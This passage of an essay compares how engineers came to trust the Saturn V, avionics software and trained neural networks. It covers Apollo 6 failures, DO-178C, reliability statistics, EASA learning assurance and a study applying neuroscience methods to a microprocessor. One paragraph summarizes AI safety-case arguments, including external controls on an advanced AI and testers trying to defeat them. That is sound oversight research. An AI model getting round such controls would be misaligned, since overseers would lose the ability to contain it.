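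The injector is probably the part of the Saturn V that most resembles a trained network. The engineers tried one version after another, scored each by how quickly combustion settled, and kept what worked. Unlike gradient descent, they usually had a physical reason for the next change, and they could say what every hole and baffle was for, even if they couldn't say why one diameter worked better than another.

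The tests with explosive charges also showed that the engine would recover from an oscillation in flight, provided the disturbance was no worse than those in the tests. The engineers didn't need to know what would cause the oscillation to rely on this result.

### Cracks that nobody had to find

The engineers reasoned similarly about welds. The second stage's hydrogen tank was 65 feet long and 33 feet across, with miles of welds that might contain tiny cracks. According to the National Academies, engineers studied aluminium with similar cracks and calculated the pressure at which a crack of each size would start to grow. They then filled every second-stage tank with liquid hydrogen and raised the pressure to 5 percent above the maximum required in flight. If no crack grew during the test, none should grow at the lower pressures of flight.

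This procedure shows how someone can understand a tank without knowing every detail of its metal. The engineers didn't know the grain along every weld, and after the test they didn't need to. But they had to know how a crack grows to explain why passing at a higher pressure made the tank safe at a lower one.

The conclusion holds only if the flight is no harsher than the test in any way that affects a crack. Filling the tank with liquid hydrogen for the test was therefore important, because aluminium behaves somewhat differently at −253°C than at room temperature. Engineers had also tested the fuel lines of the J-2 engines on the ground, but they missed a difference between conditions on the ground and in space.

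### The second flight

The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, Apollo 6, took off without a crew on 4 April 1968 and had trouble with all three stages. The flight fully met only nine of its sixteen primary objectives, according to Marshall Space Flight Center's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968).

The first stage's engines performed well, but between 110 and 140 seconds into the flight the rocket repeatedly stretched and compressed along its length. Engineers call this pogo, after the pogo stick. A long rocket has a natural frequency of vibration, and so does the liquid oxygen in the pipes that feed its engines. If the two frequencies are close, the rocket's vibration disturbs the flow of oxygen, the uneven flow makes the thrust rise and fall, and the changing thrust makes the rocket vibrate more.

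Engineers already knew about pogo from the Titan II, the rocket of the earlier Gemini programme, and *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site, says that they had analysed the Saturn V's lengthwise stability extensively before its first flight. But the second rocket differed from the first in ways that seemed unimportant. Urquhart (2010), in *JANNAF Lessons Learned Panel Selected Saturn V History*, reports that rigid oxygen pipes had replaced flexible ones that were hard to manufacture. The flexible pipes had given slightly under pressure, which was part of the reason the first flight had not suffered badly from pogo.

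*Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, adds two more differences. The first flight had carried what the book calls "a hunk of junk" to match the weight of the lunar lander. Apollo 6 carried a test article with the lander's shape as well as its weight, which changed how the mass was distributed. Two of the engines had also accidentally been tuned to the same frequency, although engineers normally gave them different frequencies to keep them from acting together.

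The pipe's obvious job was to carry oxygen to the engine, and a rigid pipe does that as well as a flexible one. The pipe's stiffness was a material detail that a designer might reasonably leave out. It mattered because of a connection between the pipes, the engines and the payload, so nobody could have found the problem by inspecting the pipe alone.

At one point 1,000 engineers were working on pogo. They tried putting helium into the oxygen lines, because gas compresses easily and might absorb the surges. Rocketdyne ran six tests in California, and in four of them the helium made the oscillations worse. Marshall's engineers tried it too and saw no oscillations. So the engineers could explain the problem well but couldn't reliably predict what a particular remedy would do. After tests at both sites, they chose to trap helium in cavities inside valves just above the engines. In effect, this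 restored some of the give that the system had lost with the flexible pipes. It worked on the third flight and on every later one.

The second stage lost two of its five engines. Engine 2 shut down about 413 seconds into the flight after a leak in the fuel line to its igniter, a small chamber that lights the main engine. Engine 3 was working properly, but it shut down too, because somebody had crossed the wires that controlled the two engines' oxygen valves. The third stage reached orbit, but its engine did not restart because its igniter line had also leaked.

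Crossed wires explained how one fault could stop two engines, but not why the fuel lines had leaked. The lines had passed their tests on the ground, so engineers at the Arnold Engineering Development Center in Tennessee ran the engine parts in a vacuum, as in space. Each fuel line included a bellows, a short flexible section with accordion-like folds. In the vacuum, the bellows shook violently and failed immediately after the fuel reached its peak flow.

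In the ground tests, a coat of liquid air on the outside of the line had damped the vibration, but the line would have no such coat in space. Accounts differ on how the liquid air got there. *Chariots for Apollo* says that engineers had sprayed it on to cool the line. *Apollo 6* (2009), a page on a spaceflight blog, says that the cold hydrogen inside liquefied the surrounding air in the steel mesh round the line. The blog is a weaker source, but its explanation fits the physics well, since liquid hydrogen is easily cold enough to liquefy air. It also better explains why the engineers overlooked the liquid air, because they would hardly have forgotten something they had sprayed on. The engineers redesigned the line without a bellows.

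A panel had also fallen off the section that held the lander, just after the pogo began. James Chamberlin, an engineer in Houston, traced the loss to pressure that had built up as moisture trapped inside the panel's honeycomb heated up, although pogo had been an obvious suspect. The remedy was a layer of cork on the outside and holes to let the pressure escape.

None of these faults involved a new law of nature. Engineers would not have known where to look from a complete list of the rocket's atoms, even though it would have included the crossed wires, the bellows and the moisture. The National Academies say engineers compared the measurements from the flight with their records of the parts and connections, then reproduced the problems on the ground. They knew from a design description which parts could make a J-2 lose power or fail to start, and because the second and third stages both used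 J-2s, one weak part could account for failures on both.

The engineers were less successful at deciding which faults could wait. Urquhart reports that on three later flights, the centre engine of the second stage shook at 16 or 17 cycles a second. The engineers considered this harmless because the shaking stayed near that engine and seemed to limit itself. A fix was planned for Apollo 13 but was delayed. On that flight the shaking reached 24 times the force of gravity, and the centre engine shut down early. The engineers installed the fix on the next rocket, and the shaking did not recur.

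### Understanding that no one person had

Probably no single person understood the whole Saturn V. The rocket had about 6 million parts. In the foreword to Bilstein's history, William Lucas, then the director of Marshall, writes that 300,000 people from 20,000 private firms were involved in developing it. One Marshall veteran told Bilstein that he would prefer a history that named nobody, because every achievement had depended on dozens of people.

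These people could still build a rocket together because most of them needed to know very little about one another's parts. For example, by Oefelein and Yang's figures, the pipe to an F-1 engine's pump had to deliver 1,804 kilograms of oxygen a second, at −183°C and about four and a half times atmospheric pressure. The people who built the tank had to meet those conditions, but they didn't need to know how the injector worked. Rocketdyne could treat the tank as a source of oxygen. The tanks also depended on the engine, which heated some oxygen and helium and sent them back to keep the tanks under pressure.

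Writing down an interface is difficult. Rocketdyne was developing the F-1 before anyone had designed a rocket to use it, and NASA did not confirm until January 1962 that the Saturn V's first stage would use five F-1s. The engine's designers guessed what a rocket might require and kept the connections as simple as they could, but they still had to redesign parts of the engine once they knew the real requirements.

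NASA kept records of the specifications of every part and of the interfaces between parts. People had to update these records whenever a part changed and check that the hardware matched them. They had to check the connections too, because a wiring harness with no defects can still be plugged into the wrong place. This evidently did not happen with the wires on Apollo 6. NASA also relied on people who moved between organisations. Marshall kept monitors at Rocketdyne's factory and test site, and one of them reported that engine 014 "apparently has a dog of a thrust chamber". After Apollo 6, the astronaut Charles Duke went to Huntsville to keep information flowing between Marshall and the spacecraft centre in Houston.

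Engineers who each understand part of a machine can combine their knowledge through an interface document, but only for the conditions somebody thought to write down. A stiff pipe and a flexible one would both have met a specification that gave the oxygen's flow, temperature and pressure but not the stiffness of its pipe. Interface documents therefore work badly for problems like pogo. In Simon's terms, the rocket was nearly decomposable for most purposes, but not for vibration along its length.

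For most questions, it doesn't seem to matter that no individual understood the whole rocket, as long as somebody can find the people who know the relevant parts and get them to work out an answer together. The engineers did this after Apollo 6, at great expense but quite quickly. The third Saturn V carried three astronauts round the Moon in December 1968, less than nine months later.

### What the drawings left out

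The drawings of the Saturn V's F-1 engine survived, despite a popular story that NASA could not build the rocket today because it lost the blueprints. The story has some truth behind it, because Bilstein wrote in 1980 that many of the programme's technical manuals had already disappeared or been scattered. In about 2012, engineers at Marshall began to study the F-1 as a possible model for the boosters of a new heavy rocket, and they took engines apart even though they had the drawings. Nick Case, one of the engineers, said in a NASA release carried by SpaceRef that his team had pulled out the F-1's drawings and data packages and also studied an engine that Marshall still had.

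The original engineers drew the F-1 engine by hand, under great time pressure, and changed it repeatedly as they tested it. Workers then built each engine largely by hand, with small peculiarities that nobody recorded. To find out what an F-1 was actually like, a later team scanned one with patterns of light. *Blast from the Past*, a report on Space.com, describes how the team used these scans to make new three-dimensional computer drawings of the gas generator. Some of the original tools no longer existed, so the team had to scan the head of one unusual bolt and print a metal tool to fit it.

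Day explains in *A mighty thunderous silence* that the study was also largely a way to train younger engineers. In January 2013 they fired a gas generator from an F-1, for the first time in more than 35 years. They had made new seals for it because the old ones had hardened or rotted.

The younger engineers especially admired the welding. An F-1 contained thousands of welds, and a drawing can show where a weld goes but can't teach anyone to make it. Rocketdyne had learned this in the 1960s, when it chose a new alloy for part of the turbine and found that the metal cracked beside the welds. Bilstein writes that the company worked for a long time to find the right conditions and train its welders, and eventually switched to an automatic process. It also replaced hand-held torches with an enormous furnace for sealing the tubes of the thrust chamber, partly because results varied from worker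 to worker. Workers still applied the sealing alloy with hand-held spray guns, along 900 metres of joints. Later engineers can look up the skills that Rocketdyne turned into procedures, but much of the remaining skill was lost when the workers left.

The team also found that somebody had started to drill a hole in the wrong place in one injector, then stopped, moved the bit, and drilled it in the right place. The factory kept the part, so somebody must have decided that the false start would do no harm. They were in effect applying the rule about which material details a description can omit. The drawing did not record the mistake or the decision.

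The drawings show exactly where each baffle goes, but not whether the engine needs all of them. Removing one would leave room for more injector holes and might make the engine more powerful, or it might bring back the instability. The 2013 team hoped to find out with computer models. The welders of the 1960s could have taught the team a great deal about welding, but nobody from the original programme could have answered this question without building an engine with fewer baffles and setting off a charge in it.

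## Engineering practice: how much understanding is required before a system is trusted

Rocketdyne's engineers never fully explained why the F-1 rocket engine burned smoothly, yet NASA launched astronauts on rockets powered by five F-1s each. Engineers often accept a machine that they only partly understand if they have other evidence that it will work. Most of that evidence depends on someone knowing what each part is for.

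Engineers first write down requirements, which state what the machine must do and in what conditions. They then qualify the parts by testing samples in conditions at least as harsh as those of real use, and keep the manufacturing process the same afterwards so that the results still apply. They also leave safety margins. An airliner's structure, for example, must normally withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. If engineers expect a wing to carry at most 100 tonnes, it has to hold 150. The extra 50 tonnes covers a weak batch of metal or an error in the calculations, and nobody needs to know in advance which will occur.

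A safety margin protects only against the kind of load it was calculated for. A fuel line can be twice as strong as its internal pressure requires and still fail from vibration. Engineers can leave a margin for vibration only if they know that it matters, and they learned that it mattered for the J-2 engine's fuel lines only from the Apollo 6 flight.

A part's test results may also depend on what surrounds it. In 1928 engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, fitted a metal cowling round the engine of a Curtiss Hawk biplane, and its speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. Hansen writes in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* that the cowling would have worked much less well on some other aircraft of the time, because its effect depended on the shape of the aeroplane behind it.

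### DO-178C and the purpose of every line

When software gives a wrong answer, it's because somebody made a mistake in the program or its requirements, not because the software wore out or came from a weak batch. The aviation industry therefore concentrates on how people develop software. Its main standard since 2011 has been DO-178C, which regulators accept as a way of getting airborne software approved.

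Under DO-178C, developers first assign the software a level by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for software that has no effect on safety. The standard lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, the lowest level with any.

Many of the objectives concern traceability, which means that the project's records link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, a high-level requirement might be that a warning sounds when an aircraft flies below 500 feet, unless its wheels are locked down. From this, engineers derive low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as how often to read the altimeter and what to do if a sensor sends no signal. Programmers then write the code, and testers base their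 tests on the requirements rather than the code.

These links let an engineer find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that no requirement calls for. The developers also record which code runs during the tests. If some code never runs, they have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose, in which case they remove it.

At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, a warning that sounds only when the aircraft is low and its wheels are not locked needs three tests. In the first, both conditions are true and the warning sounds. In the other two, a different condition is false each time and the warning stays silent. A warning that required ten conditions to be true would need 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

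A program developed in this way comes with much of its own design description. However, traceability shows only that the code does what the requirements specify, not that the requirements are safe. On Boeing's 737 MAX, the flight-control function MCAS behaved as specified, but the specification allowed false readings from a single sensor to make it push the nose down repeatedly, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

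### Measuring what nobody can calculate

Engineers sometimes know what a part is for but cannot calculate how well a given version of it will perform. This was true of aircraft propellers in 1916, when William Durand and Everett Lesley began testing them in a small wind tunnel at Stanford University. By 1926 they had tested 125 (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). The propellers came in families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, and Durand and Lesley also varied the air speed and rotation speed.

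Historians paid little attention to this work until Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, made it a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Vincenti called the method parameter variation. Engineers systematically change the quantities that define a device and its working conditions, record its performance, and use the results in place of a theory they don't have. Aircraft designers used the Stanford data for years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

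The method still needed some theory. The models were three feet across, much smaller than real propellers, so Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, devoted part of his report to the law of similitude, which relates a model's performance to that of a full-sized version. Two propellers of the same shape should have about the same efficiency if they have the same value of

airspeed / (revolutions per second × diameter).

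For example, a three-foot model turning 30 times a second in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has a value of 0.65, as does a nine-foot propeller turning 25 times a second at 100 miles an hour. A designer could therefore use the model's measured efficiency to estimate the larger propeller's. The rule ignores some effects of size and speed, and Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, checked the model results against full-sized propellers on a real aircraft.

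The measurements also helped people explain how propellers work. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* reports that, in normal flight, a graph of the speed of the air behind the propeller against blade tip speed is a straight line whose slope depends mainly on blade width.

Even when engineers have a theory, they need measurements to find out where it fails. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes tests he ran in the 1940s on triangular wings at one and a half times the speed of sound. A new theory predicted that moving the thickest part of the wing forward would greatly reduce drag. He compared two wings in the wind tunnel, and the one with its thickest part further forward had more drag.

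Vincenti's team suspected that friction was the cause because the theory ignored it. They coated the wings with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, which dries more slowly under smooth airflow than under turbulent airflow, and then dusted them with talcum powder to see where they were still wet. Air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the better wing but only a quarter of the other. Turbulent air causes more friction, so the other wing's shape had increased friction drag while reducing another type of drag.

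People who evaluate trained networks also vary the conditions and record the results. But a propeller designer has a short list of quantities to vary, and can usually expect a propeller halfway between two tested ones to perform somewhere between them. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities for all the photographs a camera might take or all the requests people might type.

### Thirteen launches and three billion hours

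Tests alone support surprisingly weak claims about reliability. Suppose that all thirteen launches of the Saturn V had succeeded. If each launch has the same probability of success, R, and the launches are independent, the probability of thirteen successes is R¹³. To find the lowest reliability that engineers could claim with 95% confidence, they set this probability to 5%:

R¹³ = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.79.

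A rocket that failed one launch in five would still have a better than 5% chance of succeeding thirteen times in a row, as the Saturn V did if Apollo 6 counts as a success. If Apollo 6 counts as a failure, a rocket with a success rate of only about 68% would have about a 5% chance of doing at least as well as the Saturn V.

NASA put astronauts on the third Saturn V. Two perfect flights would have shown only that the rocket's reliability was above 0.22, and the second flight, Apollo 6, was far from perfect. NASA's confidence clearly came from thousands of tests of engines and other parts, and from engineers' explanations of what had gone wrong on Apollo 6 and why it would not happen again.

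The problem is much worse for the most critical aircraft systems. Regulators usually want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of one per billion hours, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/1,000,000,000), which falls to 5% when T is about three billion. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate that many hours. They would have to do so without a single failure and, strictly speaking, start again after any change to the software.

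In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined ways around this problem. One is to chart how a program improves as programmers fix it, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input was 98% after programmers removed one bug and less than 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these results and calculated how long the program would take to become reliable enough for flight control. They assumed ten inputs a second and required a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

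Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence either. If simultaneous failures happened once in ten million hours, engineers would probably not see one in 100 years of testing, but the system would still be 100 times less reliable than regulators want.

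Some systems are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system made only one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach their target in about 16 months, but they add that such systems are rare among the real-time systems they consider. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. This seems compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which is about extreme reliability in systems that run continuously.

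### What knowledge of the design adds

Knowing how a system works can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to trust it. A circuit that adds two 32-bit binary numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. If an engineer knows that the circuit is a chain of 32 one-bit adders, each of which receives a bit from each number and a carry from the adder before it, then 256 tests cover every case for all the adders, because each has only eight possible inputs. The engineer also has to check that the adders are connected correctly and that nothing else affects them. Ordinary arithmetic then shows that the circuit adds every pair correctly, including the pairs nobody has tried.

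The savings come entirely from functional decomposition. If the engineer were wrong about the connections, the 256 tests would prove very little.

Design knowledge does not provide the missing failure rate, however. Butler and Finelli argue that anyone who models a system's internal structure must still show that the model is accurate at failure rates too low to measure. They accept, for physical reasons, that electrically isolated computers will probably suffer physical faults independently, but they stress that nobody can prove this by testing. Engineers choosing between methods for making software extremely reliable have to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning that goes beyond experiment, but a design description lets them give reasons that other people can check.

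### What carries over to a trained network

Testing is the engineering practice that carries over best to neural networks. A developer can test a network far more times than anyone could test-fire rocket engines, and can use exactly the same network each time. If a network that finds runways in photographs makes no mistakes on 30,000 test images, then by the same calculation as before, its error rate is below about one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which is low enough for many uses.

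The figure holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will record in use. Suppose the network has learned to rely on the contrast between dark tarmac and green grass. It might classify every image correctly until the first snowy day. The developer could add snowy images to the tests, but only if somebody thought of snow. An engineer who knew which features the network relied on would know to test it on snow.

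Requirements carry over to neural networks in part. A developer can state from what distance and in what visibility a network must detect a runway. But *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* points out that people tend to use networks for tasks that are hard to specify in detail, and often use them for that reason. Nobody has written low-level requirements for recognising a runway from its pixels. For a language model, even the high-level requirement may be little more than helpful and harmless answers.

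A developer can trace a neural network's weight to the data and learning rule that produced it, but not to a requirement. Measuring which code the tests exercise doesn't help, because the code that runs a network is mostly a short program that multiplies and adds. A few test images will exercise all of that code and nearly all the weights without showing what any weight is for.

For the same reason, engineers can qualify the chip that runs the network and the conventional software around it, but not the parts inside the network. They would first need to find parts whose functions they could state and test. Researchers have found some, mostly in small networks, but nobody has yet completely divided a large network into such parts.

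Safety margins are also hard to apply to neural networks, because nobody knows which quantity needs the margin. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer, while a much larger change may have no effect.

Engineers can still apply their usual standard to the system around the network. For example, a conventional program could compare the runway's apparent position with the aircraft's satellite position and reject the network's answer if they disagree. Developers could trace every line of this checking program to a requirement. The network would be one unreliable part in a system whose design people understand. But developers would have to consider whether the network and the checker might fail at the same time, which is the problem Butler and Finelli found with multiple versions of a program.

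### Learning assurance and safety cases

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach to trained networks called learning assurance. EASA's *Concept Paper* sets it out for two levels of machine learning, one in which AI assists a person and one in which the two work together. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained system meets its requirements on inputs that were not used in training.

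Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data are representative. Developers must also define requirements, test the system's robustness, monitor its performance and show that it works safely within its "declared operational domain", the range of conditions in which they say it may be used.

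In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this approach, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems trained with or without labelled examples, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, applying the framework to particular areas of aviation.

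Learning assurance is a sensible adaptation of the older standard. It replaces records of why each line of code is there with records of how people chose the data and trained the network, which they know. But a good training process is weaker evidence about a particular network than a traced design is about a particular program, because the training process doesn't determine which procedure the network learns. EASA expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety. If a network's failure could bring down an aircraft, tests alone could not show that this level had been maintained, for the reasons Butler and Finelli give. Developers would have to limit what the network can do or surround it with other protections.

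Some AI researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases, as operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already do in some countries. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author has to decide what needs to be shown and persuade a reviewer that nothing important is missing, whereas a developer following DO-178C works through objectives the standard has already set.

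*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments that the developer of an advanced AI system might make. The developer could argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that external controls would prevent one. Neither argument necessarily requires knowing how the system works inside. Testers can try to get the system to do something dangerous, or try to defeat the controls, though a failed attempt may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. The developer could instead argue that the system is capable of great harm but can be trusted not to cause it. That is a claim about how the system will behave in untested situations, and good behaviour in tests gives much weaker support for it.

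### Whether tested behaviour is enough

The case for relying on tested behaviour is stronger than it may seem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works. Airlines hire pilots based on examinations and flying hours, without knowing what the pilots' neurons are doing. Engineers tested the F-1 rocket engine by setting off explosive charges inside it until they were satisfied, and it flew well. If a network has passed far more tests than any pilot, it may seem unreasonable to also demand an explanation of how it works.

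In these examples, though, trust rests on both test scores and a reason to think that untested conditions will resemble tested ones. An examiner can assume that a pilot who copes with one engine failure knows what an engine is and will not be baffled by a differently coloured cockpit, because people have long experience of how other people learn and fail. The F-1's engineers knew that a pressure disturbance was the danger, and chose a charge that produced a very large one. A developer may have little reason to expect that resemblance for a network that learned in an unfamiliar way.

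Knowing a system's design does not guarantee that it will work. The Apollo 6 engineers knew exactly what the fuel lines were for but tested them in the wrong conditions, and the lines failed in flight. Once the engineers had found the weak part, however, they could redesign it and keep most of the evidence they had gathered about the rest of the rocket. A developer who finds a serious error in a neural network usually trains it further on new examples, which may change weights throughout the network, so the developer has to run the earlier tests again.

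## Controlled tests: systems with a known design and a circuit with none

A trained network has no design drawings that people can use to check their conclusions about what its parts do. But they can first test their methods on a machine that somebody has already explained. If the methods don't lead to the known explanation, there is little reason to trust them on a network.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed such a test as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied how cells kill themselves, a subject on which researchers published about 10,000 papers a year without seeming to understand it better. A mathematics teacher had told him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He therefore imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio, knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

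The biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Removing a certain wire silences the radio. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead. The two laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Lazebnik doesn't say so, but the objects are presumably two aerials for different wavebands, and anyone who knew that would have no reason to argue.

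Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. It helps them if a component has visibly burnt out. If several adjustable components are out of tune, the catalogue is useless, because tuning changes neither their appearance nor their connections. Lazebnik was nearly certain that a trained repairman could fix the radio, and he put the difference down to language. A circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacity and leaves out its colour, and an engineer can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. (He had lost the diagram of his own radio, which he gave as part of the reason it was still broken.)

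### A processor as an experimental animal

Lazebnik's biologists were imaginary, so he could make them reason as badly as he liked. Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording (2017) reported a real experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They replaced the radio with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and analysed it with standard methods from neuroscience.

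A small team designed the 6502 processor over a few years, and computer science students learn how such processors work. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder connects the registers that hold them to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

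The material description was just as good. Another group had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The group's simulator was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

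Jonas and Kording treated the microprocessor as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game as it started up. Nobody played, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by finding out what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by jamming it on, then checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the damage had no effect on any game, and for 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

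Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading". No transistor in the 6502 is specific to *Donkey Kong*, although someone who got the same result from a brain might announce the discovery of *Donkey Kong* transistors. Suppose that one transistor handles the carry from the seventh digit of a binary sum to the eighth. If only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry while starting up, only *Donkey Kong* will fail without that transistor. We can use the result to predict correctly what breaking the transistor does to these three games, but not what it would do to a fourth, and nobody could learn from it that the transistor belongs to an adder.

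### Recording every transistor

Many neurons fire more often in response to some stimuli than to others, and neuroscientists plot this difference as a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular levels of brightness. The researchers knew from the design that none of the five transistors they plotted was directly involved in setting the brightness. The curves probably arise because different stages of a game have different screens and also require different computations.

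They next looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs had almost none, but the patterns across the whole group were nothing like those that independent transistors would produce. An adder shows how this can happen. When it adds two binary digits, the last digit of the result is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, knowing only one of them doesn't help you guess that digit, but you can work it out from both. Researchers have found similar patterns in real neurons and hoped to learn from them how neurons interact. The processor produced much the same statistics from very simple interactions.

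Brain scanners and electrodes often record the combined activity of many neurons, so Jonas and Kording also added up the switching within small regions of the chip. They found rhythms that differed between regions, with a spread of frequencies much like the brain's. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation and were little help in working out where information was going.

To trace the flow of information between the regions, they used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another. A signal can pass this test without being a cause, as a falling barometer does for rain. The method correctly indicated that the decoder affects the processor's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicated during *Donkey Kong*,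 and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during *Pitfall*. A researcher without the design could not have told which results were correct.

Sorting transistors by their connections worked somewhat better. In the part of the chip with three of the registers, an algorithm found one group that stores digits in time with the clock, others that mostly turn ones into zeros and vice versa, and another that controls the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These groups correspond to real jobs, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. But someone who knew the groups would still be very far from knowing how the processor carries out an instruction.

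Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few patterns. They chose six patterns because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared each one with 25 signals of known purpose. Two patterns followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

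Finding the clock and the read-write signal was a real but small success. Both are important parts of the design, but a person can know that a processor has a clock without knowing how it adds. The researchers could recognise the clock only because it was on their list of known signals.

Missing data can't explain these failures. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Similarly, Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. This also suggests that Lazebnik overstated the importance of language. The list of transistors and connections was as precise as any circuit diagram, but it didn't help the methods find an adder. An engineer can find one in a diagram largely because she has seen adders before.

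The study leaves open whether someone could work out the design from the complete data. Jonas and Kording blamed neuroscientists' approaches. A good electronics engineer with the same wiring list would probably do much better.

### Whether the test was fair

The neuroscientists Krakauer, Ghazanfar and their colleagues thought the experiment had failed before the analysis began. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, they objected that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly counts as behaviour. They thought recording a person playing a complete game would have been no better, because the researchers were not testing any hypothesis about what the processor had to do. In their view, an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures on the screen move, what scores points and how the game responds to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip meets these requirements.

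The best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress suggested that an animal could use this difference if nerve fibres delayed the signals from the two ears by various amounts, and if some neurons responded only when both signals arrived together. Which neuron responded would then indicate the direction. Researchers who knew what to look for later found such delays and neurons in the owl. Other researchers found that gerbils solve the same problem in another way, so a plausible procedure still has to be checked in each animal.

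The example supports Krakauer and colleagues' general point, but their advice to start with behavior works better for an owl than for a 6502 processor. The rules of *Space Invaders* are in the game's program, and the processor just carries out the instructions it receives. An engineer who started by studying how the game plays would learn a lot about the program but might still not discover the processor's adder.

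Jonas and Kording's more promising remedy was to control the processor's instructions. If the processor only repeated one mathematical operation, researchers could learn something about that operation by finding which transistors stopped it when damaged. Jonas and Kording deliberately did not do this, because neuroscientists can seldom get an animal to use only one ability at a time. Their result is therefore a good reason for caution about methods applied to complicated behaviour, but weaker evidence about what careful experiments could achieve.

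Jonas and Kording judged for themselves whether their results came close to the textbook explanation. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, proposed a stricter test of success. Anyone who claims to have reverse engineered a system must have a short description of it and be able to work out from that description the smallest set of changes that would make the system do something else. The limit on length excludes anyone who just stores a copy of the whole system and tries every change. This test is close to requiring that someone who understands a machine can build a working variant. Gurushankar and Grover proved that no single procedure can meet this standard for every possible system, but they also gave small examples where it can be met.

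### Removing parts in combination

The damage experiments had another weakness, which would remain even with a simpler task. Suppose a machine has two pumps but needs only one to run. Removing either pump alone makes no difference, so someone who tested one part at a time would conclude that the machine doesn't need pumps.

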